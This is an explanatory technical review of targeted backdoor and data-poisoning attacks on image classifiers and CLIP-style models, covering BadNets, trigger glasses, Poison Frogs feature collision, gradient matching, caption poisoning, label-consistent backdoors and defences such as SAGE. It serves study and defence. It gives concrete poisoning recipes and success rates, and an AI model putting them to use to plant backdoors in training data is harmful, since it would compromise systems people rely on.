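# Targeted backdoor attacks in which the attacker chooses the input and the class the model assigns to it

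## How an attacker can choose both the input and the class

A targeted backdoor attack on a machine-learning model has two stages. The attacker first interferes with the model's training, and later alters an input so that the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose. The usual example is a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, which any driver still sees as a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put such a note on a real stop sign, photographed it, and ran the photo through a traffic-sign detector they had trained on doctored images. The detector labelled the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

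The models are mostly classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs, usually images, into a fixed list of classes. An attacker who can make a classifier choose a particular wrong class achieves more than one who can only cause an arbitrary error. For example, a face-recognition system may well keep a door shut if it identifies a stranger as a random employee, but it will open every door in the building if it identifies him as the chief executive.

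Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for the class in which a person would place it (the source class) and c for the class the attacker wants instead (the target class). The attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that

f(x′) = c, where c ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε.

The number ε is the perturbation bound, the largest change allowed. It is a proxy for the condition that matters, which is that a person looking at x′ would still answer y. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three common distances: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel value (L∞). They add that none of them perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it. The Post-it note, for example, changes some pixels drastically, but people still see a stop sign.

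To make f(x′) = c come true, the attacker can work on x′ or on f.

### Changing the input

An attacker who changes only the input, not the model, needs a targeted adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly at test time so that a trained model puts it in the target class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed this as a search for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, for which f(x + r) = c and x + r is still a valid image. This is hard to solve exactly, so a common alternative is to fix a bound ε on the size of the change and minimise a loss J(x + δ, c) over all changes δ within that bound. With the usual cross-entropy loss, J is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to class c, so a low loss means high confidence in the attacker's class.

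Training a network also means lowering a loss, by adjusting the network's weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. The gradient of J with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would bring the loss down. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to compute an adversarial example, follows that gradient in small steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give the targeted step as

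xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, c)) ).

At each step, the attacker moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that makes class c more likely, then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The attacker repeats this step several times. The untargeted version uses a plus sign and the true class y in place of c, so it pushes the image away from the right class without controlling which class the model assigns instead. Kurakin and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, this can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They therefore targeted the class the model had rated least likely, which produces mistakes such as labeling a dog as an airplane. In their later experiments they kept ε at 16 or below on a 0–255 scale, a range in which people see slight noise at most.

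Mądry, Makelov and colleagues established PGD as a standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They started the untargeted version from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

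This gives the attacker a great deal of control over an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner, with full access to the weights, found targeted adversarial examples for every image they tried, both on ordinary networks and on networks with a defence that seemed promising at the time. They reported results for the hardest wrong class as well as the easiest. The results for the hardest class matter more here, because an attacker who can reach only the easiest wrong class has little choice over the output.

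To compute adversarial examples, the attacker needs gradients for each new image, and therefore needs either the victim's weights or a surrogate model (one that stands in for the victim's) whose adversarial examples also fool the victim's model. Training the victim on adversarial examples also reduces the attacker's control. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker must also use whatever perturbation the calculation produces. Other researchers had already computed stickers that made a network without a backdoor misclassify stop signs, but Gu and colleagues note that someone who controls the training can use any sticker.

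### Changing the model

The other route is to change the model, f. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves as intended. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists two other methods, editing a model's weights directly and tampering with its architecture, and describes data poisoning as the most common in the research literature.

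A poisoned model may misclassify an unmodified input at test time, but the attacker must choose that input before training. A backdoor attack avoids this restriction by changing both the model and the input. The attacker makes the model respond to a trigger, which is a change made to an input to activate the backdoor. If T(x) is the input x with the trigger added and f′ is the tampered model, the attacker wants f′(T(x)) = c, where c is the chosen class, and wants f′ to treat inputs without the trigger as an untampered model would. The trigger serves the same purpose as the PGD perturbation, but it exploits a weakness the attacker planted, whereas PGD searches for one the model already has.

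Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked, and attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs from other classes that the model puts in the target class. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, states that backdoor attackers want both to be high. Clean accuracy alone is therefore almost useless for telling whether a model has a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) argues for reporting attack success rate for the same reason.

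The words "from other classes" matter because they exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), counts those inputs, so a perfectly accurate model that ignored the trigger would score 10% on a test set with ten equally sized classes.

### The first backdoors

Gu and colleagues consider a user who outsources training because training a large network is expensive. The user sends the training data and a description of the network to an outside firm, which returns the trained weights. The user then tests the model on held-out data and rejects it if its accuracy is too low, so a malicious trainer must insert a backdoor while keeping that accuracy high enough to pass.

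A trainer who could change the architecture could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and a final layer that overrides the classifier's answer when the trigger appears. But the user has fixed the architecture, so the trainer has to produce the same behaviour through the weights alone. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies the labels they wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

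The first trials used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They covered all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit. For every pairing, the backdoored network assigned the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honestly trained network's. Some of the backdoored network's first-layer filters had learned to detect the trigger.

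The traffic-sign attacks used three triggers, each the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and one of a flower. The resulting detectors classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor.

The well-known stop sign attack is weaker evidence of control over the class than the digit attack. The detector had only three classes (stop, speed limit and warning), which leaves an attacker two to choose from, and the demonstration on a real street used a single photograph. The sticker also causes some errors in a detector without a backdoor. In a companion experiment, where the trigger led to a random wrong class, the yellow square lowered the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored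 detector's accuracy fell to 1.3%, so the backdoor accounts for most of the errors. Without such controls, an attack's success rate can include errors that a clean model would also make.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker with far less access and knowledge. Their attacker is an insider who can slip a few labelled pictures into a face-recognition company's training set but has seen neither the model nor the rest of the data. The dataset held around 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

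In the narrowest version, the attacker takes one photograph of person A, makes five copies with a little random noise, and labels them as person B. After training, the model identified the photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it as B in all ten repetitions of the experiment. Clean accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%, against 97.83% for a model trained on clean data. This attack works for only one photograph, so to let anyone pass as B, Chen and colleagues used a pair of glasses as the trigger. With 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The glasses could be an ordinary pair from a shop, whereas earlier work with adversarial examples had needed frames made specially for each wearer. When the trigger was a pattern of random noise blended into the whole picture, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of over 97%.

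The five poisoned pictures should be measured as a share of person B's pictures rather than of all 600,000, because the training procedure drew the same number of pictures of each person in every pass. The dataset averaged fewer than 500 pictures per person, so five is about one in a hundred and 115 is about a fifth. An insider could still add either number by hand. The result also depends heavily on the trigger. When Chen and colleagues faintly blended large black-framed glasses into 57 training images and tested with the glasses at full strength, the success rate was 7.25%.

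### One target class, a fixed table, or a free choice

The glasses backdoor is an all-to-one attack, meaning that the model identifies everyone who wears the glasses as the same person. This is the usual setting in research. For example, *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) follows the common recipe for a BadNets-style attack, which adds the trigger to 10% of the images in every class and gives all of those images the same label. The stop-sign backdoor is narrower because Gu and colleagues built it to make the model classify images from one source class as one target class.

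In an all-to-all attack, each source class has its own fixed target. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label any triggered digit i as i + 1. The network has to detect the trigger and still recognise the digit, because the digit determines which wrong label to give. It assigned the attacker's labels to triggered images with an average error of 0.56%, and its error on clean images was slightly lower than that of a network trained without the backdoor.

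An all-to-all attack can produce every class, but the attacker cannot choose the class for a given input at test time. A triggered 3 becomes a 4 and cannot become a 7, because the attacker fixed the target for each class before training. To choose freely, the attacker needs triggers that encode the target class, meaning a family of triggers T(x, c) such that f′(T(x, c)) = c for every class c. The Marksman attack aims to produce this family with a single trigger generator. The success rate of such an attack has to cover all the targets, since an average over a few easy ones would be weak evidence that the attacker can choose any class.

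Backdoor attacks with more than one target class are understudied. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* that most work still studies all-to-one attacks, partly because researchers assume that several targets mean a low success rate. Some of this supposed weakness came from poor pairings of classes and targets. Wang and colleagues raised the success rate by choosing more carefully which classes to group together and which target to give each group. The average gains were 6.7% on CIFAR-10, 16.4% on CIFAR-100 and 14.1% on Tiny-ImageNet.

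### Two senses in which an image looks right

Papers on backdoors often call an attack stealthy because its images look right to a person. This can mean that a person would agree with the labels on the poisoned training images, which is the clean-label condition (the opposite is dirty-label). It can also mean that the attacked test image still looks like its source class. People confuse these two properties, but neither implies the other.

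The stop sign example meets the test-time condition because the sign on the road is plainly a stop sign. It fails the clean-label condition because the training set contained pictures of stop signs labelled as speed limits, which anybody looking through the data could have spotted.

*Checkerboard* (2026) can illustrate the reverse case. Its attacker adds a trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, c, and leaves every label unchanged, so a person checking the labels would find nothing to correct. The attacker can still present any input at test time. Suppose the trigger is a pattern blended across the picture, and the attacker blends it in so heavily that a person can no longer see the source class. The model may well still assign the image to c. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in which they showed their poisoned models the bare pattern with no face behind it,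 and the models always returned the target class. Their poisons were dirty-label, so the experiment supports only the test-time part of this example.

The trigger can be fainter in the training data than at test time, and a headline success rate may have been measured with the stronger one. In their tests with 115 training images that were each 20% random noise, the attack succeeded 1.83% of the time when the test image was 10% noise and 97.43% of the time when it was 50% noise. The formal goal includes only the test-time condition. Clean labels help the attacker get past whoever inspects the data.

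### What the attacker has to control

Attacks with similar success rates can demand very different access. In rising order of strength, the attacker may be able to:

- add data, as the insider in Chen and colleagues' experiments does, with labels of his own but no hold on anyone else's examples;
- alter the existing training data and its labels, without any say in how the training runs;
- train the model, as in BadNets, where the attacker may change the data, the training settings or the final weights, provided the model keeps the agreed architecture and passes the user's accuracy check.

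An attacker who trains the model has much more control than one who can only poison some of its training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an outsider has to keep the poisoned share small, typically 5% or less, to avoid alerting the people building the model. A malicious builder can poison all of the data, and a defence that works against a 5% share may not work against a larger one.

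The attacks do not fall into a strict order by the access they require. The Checkerboard attacker cannot change labels, which makes him weaker than Chen and colleagues' insider, but he needs images from the target class, which the insider does not. He designs the trigger before seeing any training image and uses no surrogate model or optimisation. The attacks also differ in the access they need at test time, since wearing sunglasses in front of a camera requires much less access than setting the value of each pixel in a file.

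Abbasi and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by where the backdoor enters (training data, model parameters, or the input at test time), what the trigger looks like (a patch, a blended pattern, a natural object such as glasses, or a geometric warp), whether the labels are dirty or clean, how the network encodes the backdoor internally, and what task the model performs. They also include hybrids that need both a poisoned model and a perturbation computed at test time. They don't classify attacks by how many target classes the attacker can reach, or by whether the attacker picks the target before or after training, and their formula for attack success rate has only one target. An attack that can reach only one class can therefore be classified the same way as one that can reach every class.

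## Poison Frogs: misclassifying one chosen image without altering it

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that makes a model misclassify a chosen test image without altering that image. The attacker picks the image and a wrong class for it, then plants other images in the training data so that the trained model puts the chosen image in that class. The attack was designed for cases where the attacker cannot alter the input. For example, a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email cannot edit that email, and a guard at a staffed entrance may not let a visitor wear strange glasses in front of the face-recognition camera.

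Chen and colleagues' insider did much the same with five mislabelled copies of a photograph. Shafahi and colleagues added the condition that every label must look correct. Their attacker therefore does not need to control the labelling, and could leave a poisoned image on the web for a data-collection bot to pick up. The attacker needs to know the network and its weights, but not the rest of the training data. Shafahi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because many developers start from well-known pretrained networks.

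### Feature collision

The poison has to look like the target class to a person, while the network represents it almost exactly as it represents the chosen image. Write t for the chosen image, b for a base image (an ordinary picture from the target class) and φ(x) for the position of an image x in feature space, which here means the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. The attacker computes the poison p as

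p = argminₓ ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the chosen image in feature space, and making it small produces what Shafahi and colleagues call a feature collision. The second term, weighted by β, is the squared distance between the poison and the base image in pixels, and it keeps the two looking alike. A larger β makes the poison look more like the base image but leaves it farther from the chosen image in feature space. Both terms can be small at once because φ is so nonlinear that a slight change to the pixels can move an image a long way in feature space.

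Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness, and the poison is an adversarial example. If the attacker wants a model to classify a particular fish as a dog, the base image is a dog, and the attacker perturbs it until an unpoisoned network would classify it as a fish. The calculation resembles PGD because it alternates a gradient step that reduces the feature distance with a step back towards the base image. In one variant, Shafahi and colleagues replaced the step back with a rule that each pixel value could change by at most 2 on a scale of 0–255, and clipped the image after every gradient step to enforce this limit.

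In an ordinary attack, the attacker would perturb the fish photograph until the network classified it as a dog. In Poison Frogs, the attacker cannot alter that photograph, so they instead perturb a photograph of a dog until the network classifies it as a fish, then let the victim train on it with the label "dog".

Retraining the network on the poison causes the misclassification. The last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in feature space. Ignoring a constant term, it classifies an image x as a dog when the score w·φ(x) is positive, where w is a list of weights. The poison p starts on the fish side of the boundary with a dog label, so training changes w until w·φ(p) is positive. The score of the chosen fish t can differ from the poison's by at most ‖w‖ · ‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖, which is small if the collision is close, so the boundary tends to move past both images together. The chosen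 fish is not in the training set, so training never corrects the mistake.

Shafahi and colleagues compare this poisoning to adversarial training, which defends a network by training it on correctly labelled adversarial examples. The poisoned network becomes more robust to images of dogs perturbed to pass as fish, but it misclassifies an unaltered image of a fish.

### Retraining only the last layer

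The first experiment used transfer learning, in which a developer retrains part of a trained network for a new task. Shafahi and colleagues froze all of InceptionV3, a large image classifier, except the last layer, which they retrained on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They then ran the attack 1,099 times, once for each image in the test set, using one poison image each time.

The attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. As the theory predicts, the decision boundary rotated, by 23 degrees on average and mostly in the first pass through the data.

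The 100% success rate depends on the training set being small. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% is not generally achievable in transfer learning. They repeated the attack with cats as a third class and again succeeded on all 100 images they tried, but the weights still outnumbered the training images. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the work, asked them to tone down the transfer-learning claims or support them with more evidence. A later result supports the reviewer's concern. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) ran feature collision against a pretrained network on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded in only 15–35% of trials, even with 500 poisons.

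### Training the whole network

In the second experiment, Shafahi and colleagues let every layer change. They trained a small version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10, starting from weights already trained on clean data and running ten more passes with the poison included. In their first example, the chosen image was an airplane and the poison was a frog, which gave the paper its title.

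A single poison failed when retraining could also change the network's features. Before retraining, the poison frog and the chosen airplane overlapped in feature space, as intended. During retraining, the network's early layers changed so that the frog moved back among the other frogs, while the airplane stayed with the airplanes. The final boundary barely moved. With frozen features, the network can fit the poison only by moving the boundary, which also puts the chosen image in the poison's class. A network that can change its features can instead learn to tell the two images apart, which repairs the flaw in the feature extractor that the poison exploits.

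Shafahi and colleagues made the chosen image harder to separate from the poisons by blending a faint copy of it into each one, at up to 30% opacity. They also used many poisons, each built from a different base image. The network would then have to learn features that distinguish the chosen image from all of them, and it often put the chosen image in the target class instead. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network label a chosen bird as a dog. This figure comes from 30 trials, so it could easily be off by ten points or more.

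The attack needed the collision, the overlay and the variety of base images. Poisons made from one base image failed because they worked as ordinary adversarial training and made the network more robust. The attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 target airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% of random airplanes.

These results are weaker evidence than the first experiment's. The clean network's accuracy was only 74.5%, and training began from already trained weights rather than from scratch. The overlay also makes the clean-label condition harder to meet. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 30% overlay is often hard to recognise on images this small, but they admit that some of the poisoned frogs do not look clean.

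### Gradient matching

Later attacks were designed to depend less on one known set of features. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) surrounded the chosen image with poisons in feature space so that the attack could transfer to networks the attacker had never seen. A refinement called bullseye polytope places the chosen image near the centre of the poisons. Both attacks still work best when the victim's features hardly change.

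An attacker who wants to poison a network trained from scratch must choose the poisons that give the lowest loss on (t, c), the chosen image with the wrong label, for a network whose weights depend on those same poisons. Solving this exactly would require differentiating through the entire training run. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated the solution by looking a few training steps ahead, and gave the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put MetaPoison's computation for CIFAR-10 at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data, and estimated that producing one poisoned version of ImageNet would take over 500 days on a graphics processor.

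Their own method, gradient matching, takes less than four hours. It starts from what the attacker would do if labels did not matter, which is to put the chosen image in the training set with the wrong label. Training would then follow the gradient of the loss on that mislabelled image and learn the mistake. The clean-label attacker cannot add it, but can perturb other images so that together they push the weights in the same direction. With θ for the network's weights and J for the loss, the attacker picks images xᵢ that really belong to class c and looks for small perturbations δᵢ that maximise

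cos( ∇θ J(t, c), Σᵢ ∇θ J(xᵢ + δᵢ, c) ).

The first gradient is the weight change the attacker wants, and the second is the one the poisons produce. The cosine measures whether they point the same way and ignores their lengths, which vary greatly during training. Unlike PGD's gradients, these are taken with respect to the network's weights, and they cover every layer, so changing the early layers during training no longer defeats the attack so easily.

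Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's. Assuming that the gradients stay aligned is a strong assumption, because the attacker computes the alignment at one set of weights and the victim's network passes through many others. But when they measured the alignment, it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and turned negative on clean data.

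On CIFAR-10, they compared the objectives within one framework, using a ResNet-18 (a standard mid-sized image network) trained from scratch. They poisoned 1% of the images and changed each pixel value by at most 16. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, the bullseye objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. The full MetaPoison method reached 42.5%. Much of the gain comes from accounting for the random crops and flips that developers apply to images during training. Gradient matching succeeded 91.25% of the time when the attacker included them in the calculation, compared with 32.5% when the attacker ignored them.

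The ImageNet result drew the most attention. The attacker poisoned 0.05% of the training images, changing no pixel value by more than 8, and succeeded in 80% of runs against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The attacker knew the victim model's architecture, but not its starting weights or the order of its training data.

Every poison comes from the target class, so the budget is a much larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. With 1,000 classes, 0.05% of the dataset is about half of an average class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a 1% budget is a tenth of the class. The success rates come from only ten chosen images per setting, each tested on eight newly trained networks.

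Poisons can work against a system whose design the attacker doesn't know, but less reliably. Under the conditions of a standard benchmark, poisons computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against the same architecture and 8% of the time against VGG11, an older design. Computing them on six networks of three designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. They targeted a single image and used a looser perturbation bound of 32. The model ranked the attacker's class first in one of five runs and among its top five classes in all five.

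### False captions

An attacker who does without clean labels needs far fewer examples. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models like CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions scraped from the web. These models have one network for images and one for text, trained together to place each picture close to its own caption in a shared space and far from other captions. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a basketball" and picks the nearest.

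The attack adds the chosen picture itself to the training data, with captions that describe the wrong class. This is not a clean-label attack, since anyone who compared a caption with the picture would see that it was false. Carlini and Terzis argue that nobody reads the captions, because people train on web data to avoid that labour. Training could fit a false pair by changing the embedding of either the picture or the caption, but only changing the picture's embedding helps the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, so that the easiest way to fit them all is to change the picture's embedding.

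With three false pairs among 3 million, the model had a 40% chance of assigning the chosen picture to the attacker's class, out of 1,000 ImageNet classes. With 15 false pairs among 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. The mechanism is closer to Chen and colleagues' five copies than to feature collision, because the model memorises a wrong answer for a picture in its training data. Getting the pairs into the data looks feasible. Han and colleagues cite work showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, by buying expired domains, which amounts to roughly 40,000 pairs.

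### Success rates and defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments confirm that gradient matching works, but its success rate varies widely between images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. About 59% of the picture-class pairs succeeded in every trial, and about 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

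They then tried to predict, without running an attack, which images would be difficult. For each test image, they recorded how often networks trained on clean data classified it correctly, over 100 training runs and at every stage of training. The attack succeeded on the 50 airplanes with the highest scores 47.28% of the time, and on the 50 with the lowest 93.83% of the time. The gap can widen when less of the data is poisoned. For dogs, the two groups were almost equally vulnerable with 1% of the data poisoned, but with 0.1% poisoned, the attack succeeded 26.3% of the time on the high-scoring group and 66.2% on the low-scoring one.

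Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report results on the hardest images, which seems right for anyone claiming that an attacker can choose the input. Easy images also exaggerate the attack's success because clean networks often misclassify them already. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations, the clean network already assigned the attacker's class. Xu and colleagues removed these from their comparison of target classes, but they do not report removing them from the comparison of easy and hard images. The score is also a weak predictor of success for images between the extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.144, and on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it did not predict success consistently.

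Geiping and colleagues were pessimistic about defences. Their poisons were mixed in with the clean images in feature space, so filters detected them little better than chance. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of any one example. It did help, but lowering the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on clean images by more than 20 percentage points.

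*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a statistical test that detected Witches' Brew poisoning on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues' defence, SAGE, removes individual poisons. It requires an investigator to have already confirmed some training images as poisoned and some as clean, by default two poisoned and 20 clean (two from each class). SAGE compares every other training image with these, in a feature space learned from a separate dataset, and discards those that resemble the poisons more than they resemble the clean images.

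Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several older filters. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. EPIC removes images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they seem. The results against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 16, were as follows.

| Defence | Attack success | Images removed | Poisons among them | Clean accuracy |
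|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 | 0 | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 225 | 39 | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 1,000 | 51 | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 5% | 20,174 | 60 | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 5% | 897 | 480 | 89.9% |

SAGE is the only defense that finds most of the poisons. The success rates are harder to interpret, because Deep k-NN left more than 90% of the poisons in place, yet the attack almost stopped working. Removing 225 of 50,000 images also should not lower accuracy by nearly five points. Some other difference between the defended and undefended runs probably explains much of that loss and may also explain part of the fall in attack success. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% is one successful attack.

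SAGE also needs two confirmed poisons, which someone must first find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind, so casual inspection won't reveal them. A forensic investigation after an incident might, but by then the attack may already have worked. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who expected this defence could try to make the poisons less alike.

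### What the attacker has to decide in advance

In all these attacks, the attacker fixes the image and the class before training. If the attacker later wants a different image misclassified, or the same image put in another class, the victim has to train again on new poisons. Success also depends on the class chosen. In Xu and colleagues' tests, attacks on ship images succeeded 67% of the time on average for the hardest wrong class and 93% for the easiest.

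Geiping and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one bag as safe. Their objective can cover several images of the bag, but the attacker must have those images before computing the poisons. The objective does not guarantee the same result for a new photograph from another angle.

With a trigger, the attacker does not have to choose the image in advance. Carlini and Terzis also tested a trigger, a small patch, on their dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs, each combining a patched image with a false caption, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time on other images that carried the patch. An attacker can also plant a trigger using correctly labelled images.

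## Label-consistent backdoors: adversarial perturbations in the training images

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) found that the obvious way to combine a trigger with correct labels barely works on CIFAR-10. They added the trigger to images that already belonged to the target class and left the labels unchanged.

The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in a corner of the image. Even with the pattern on 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten target classes. The dirty-label version was very effective with about 75 poisoned images.

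The naive attack fails because a network can learn to label a picture of a bird "bird" from the bird alone. Using the pattern in the corner does little to reduce the training loss further, so training does little to make the network rely on it. In the dirty-label attack, a picture of a truck is labeled "bird", and nothing in the picture except the pattern indicates that label.

Wrong labels are easy to find. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by how badly each fitted its label. The dirty-label attack had poisoned 100 of the 50,000. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, several of which were plainly mislabelled.

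### Making the image hard to classify

Their solution was to make the image's own content misleading, so that the trigger becomes the easiest way to get the label right. The attacker takes an image x from the target class c and computes

x_adv = argmax J(x′, c) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where J(x′, c) is again the loss for class c, so a high loss means that the network doubts the image belongs there. The attacker then adds the trigger to x_adv and puts the result in the training set with its true label, c.

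The attacker perturbs the images with ordinary untargeted PGD, but does so to make them hard to classify during training, not at test time. Training adjusts the weights more in response to images the network gets wrong, so the perturbed images have an unusually large influence. They all carry the same pattern, and learning that pattern is an easy way to reduce their loss.

The attacker cannot compute the perturbation on the victim's network, because that network doesn't exist yet. Tsipras and colleagues therefore computed it on a surrogate model. They chose an adversarially trained one because large perturbations computed on such a model tend to look like features of a real class, while those computed on an ordinary model often look like noise.

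In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training procedure and had access to similar data. Tsipras and colleagues also tried a surrogate with a very different architecture, trained on a different dataset with the same ten classes. The attack was weaker but still much more effective than the naive attack.

The perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 300, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so a perturbation of that length changes each value by about 300/√3,072 = 5.4 grey levels (root mean square). The limit applies to the image as a whole, so the attacker could also change 100 values by 30 each and leave the rest alone. The limit does not include the trigger, which the attacker adds separately.

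Larger perturbations made the attack more successful but the labels less believable. Tsipras and colleagues chose a perturbation size of 300 because, in their own judgement, every perturbed image they inspected at that setting still matched its label.

### Blending two classes with a GAN

They also tried making images hard to classify with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network G that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. They found the lists z₁ and z₂ that best reproduced an image from the target class and an image from another class, and generated a blend:

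x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂).

Here τ is how far the image moves towards the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues kept it at 0.2 so that the labels still looked right.

The GAN images beat the naive attack but did worse than the adversarial perturbations, especially when the perturbations were large. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this is because the blends are blurry. A network can learn to use the trigger when the image has no clear features, but at test time the attacker adds the trigger to a sharp image, such as a picture of a truck, and the truck's features outweigh the network's weak association with the trigger. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to follow the trigger even when other features indicate a different class.

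In a test of this explanation, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images before applying the trigger generally helped the attack, but adding a lot ruined it. This fits the idea that the image should be hard to classify but still contain clear features.

### Results on CIFAR-10

With a fully visible trigger and without data augmentation (random crops and flips), 75 perturbed images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the ten target classes. Those 75 images were 1.5% of the class and 0.15% of the training set. The naive attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 images.

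Accuracy on clean images did not change noticeably, except when Tsipras and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images in the target class. The network then relied completely on the trigger and misclassified clean images of that class.

Because a black-and-white square in the corner is easy to notice, "Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks" also tests a fainter trigger that only lightens or darkens the pixels underneath. On the dog class, 75 images were enough with the original trigger but not with the faint one, for which 300 were enough. Data augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially useless, since a crop can cut off a corner and a flip can move the pattern. When the pattern was copied into all four corners, augmentation increased the success rate. The paper conjectures that augmentation makes the images harder to learn and so encourages the network to use the trigger.

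The final version combined augmentation with a faint trigger in all four corners, which changed each pixel value by 16. It generally needed at least 300 images. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, using the full-strength trigger at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The full-strength pattern is obvious in the test image, but it covers only the corners, so a person can still see what the picture shows.

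The best evidence for this explanation comes from the training loss. Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 300 automobile images and measured the network's loss on them throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss with the trigger was similar to that on clean images, and often much lower, while the loss without it stayed high to the end. Because only the trigger differed, the network must have been relying on it to label these images correctly.

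The poisoned images were also harder for people to spot. When Tsipras and colleagues ranked the training images with their filter again, none of the poisoned ones they inspected was clearly mislabelled.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

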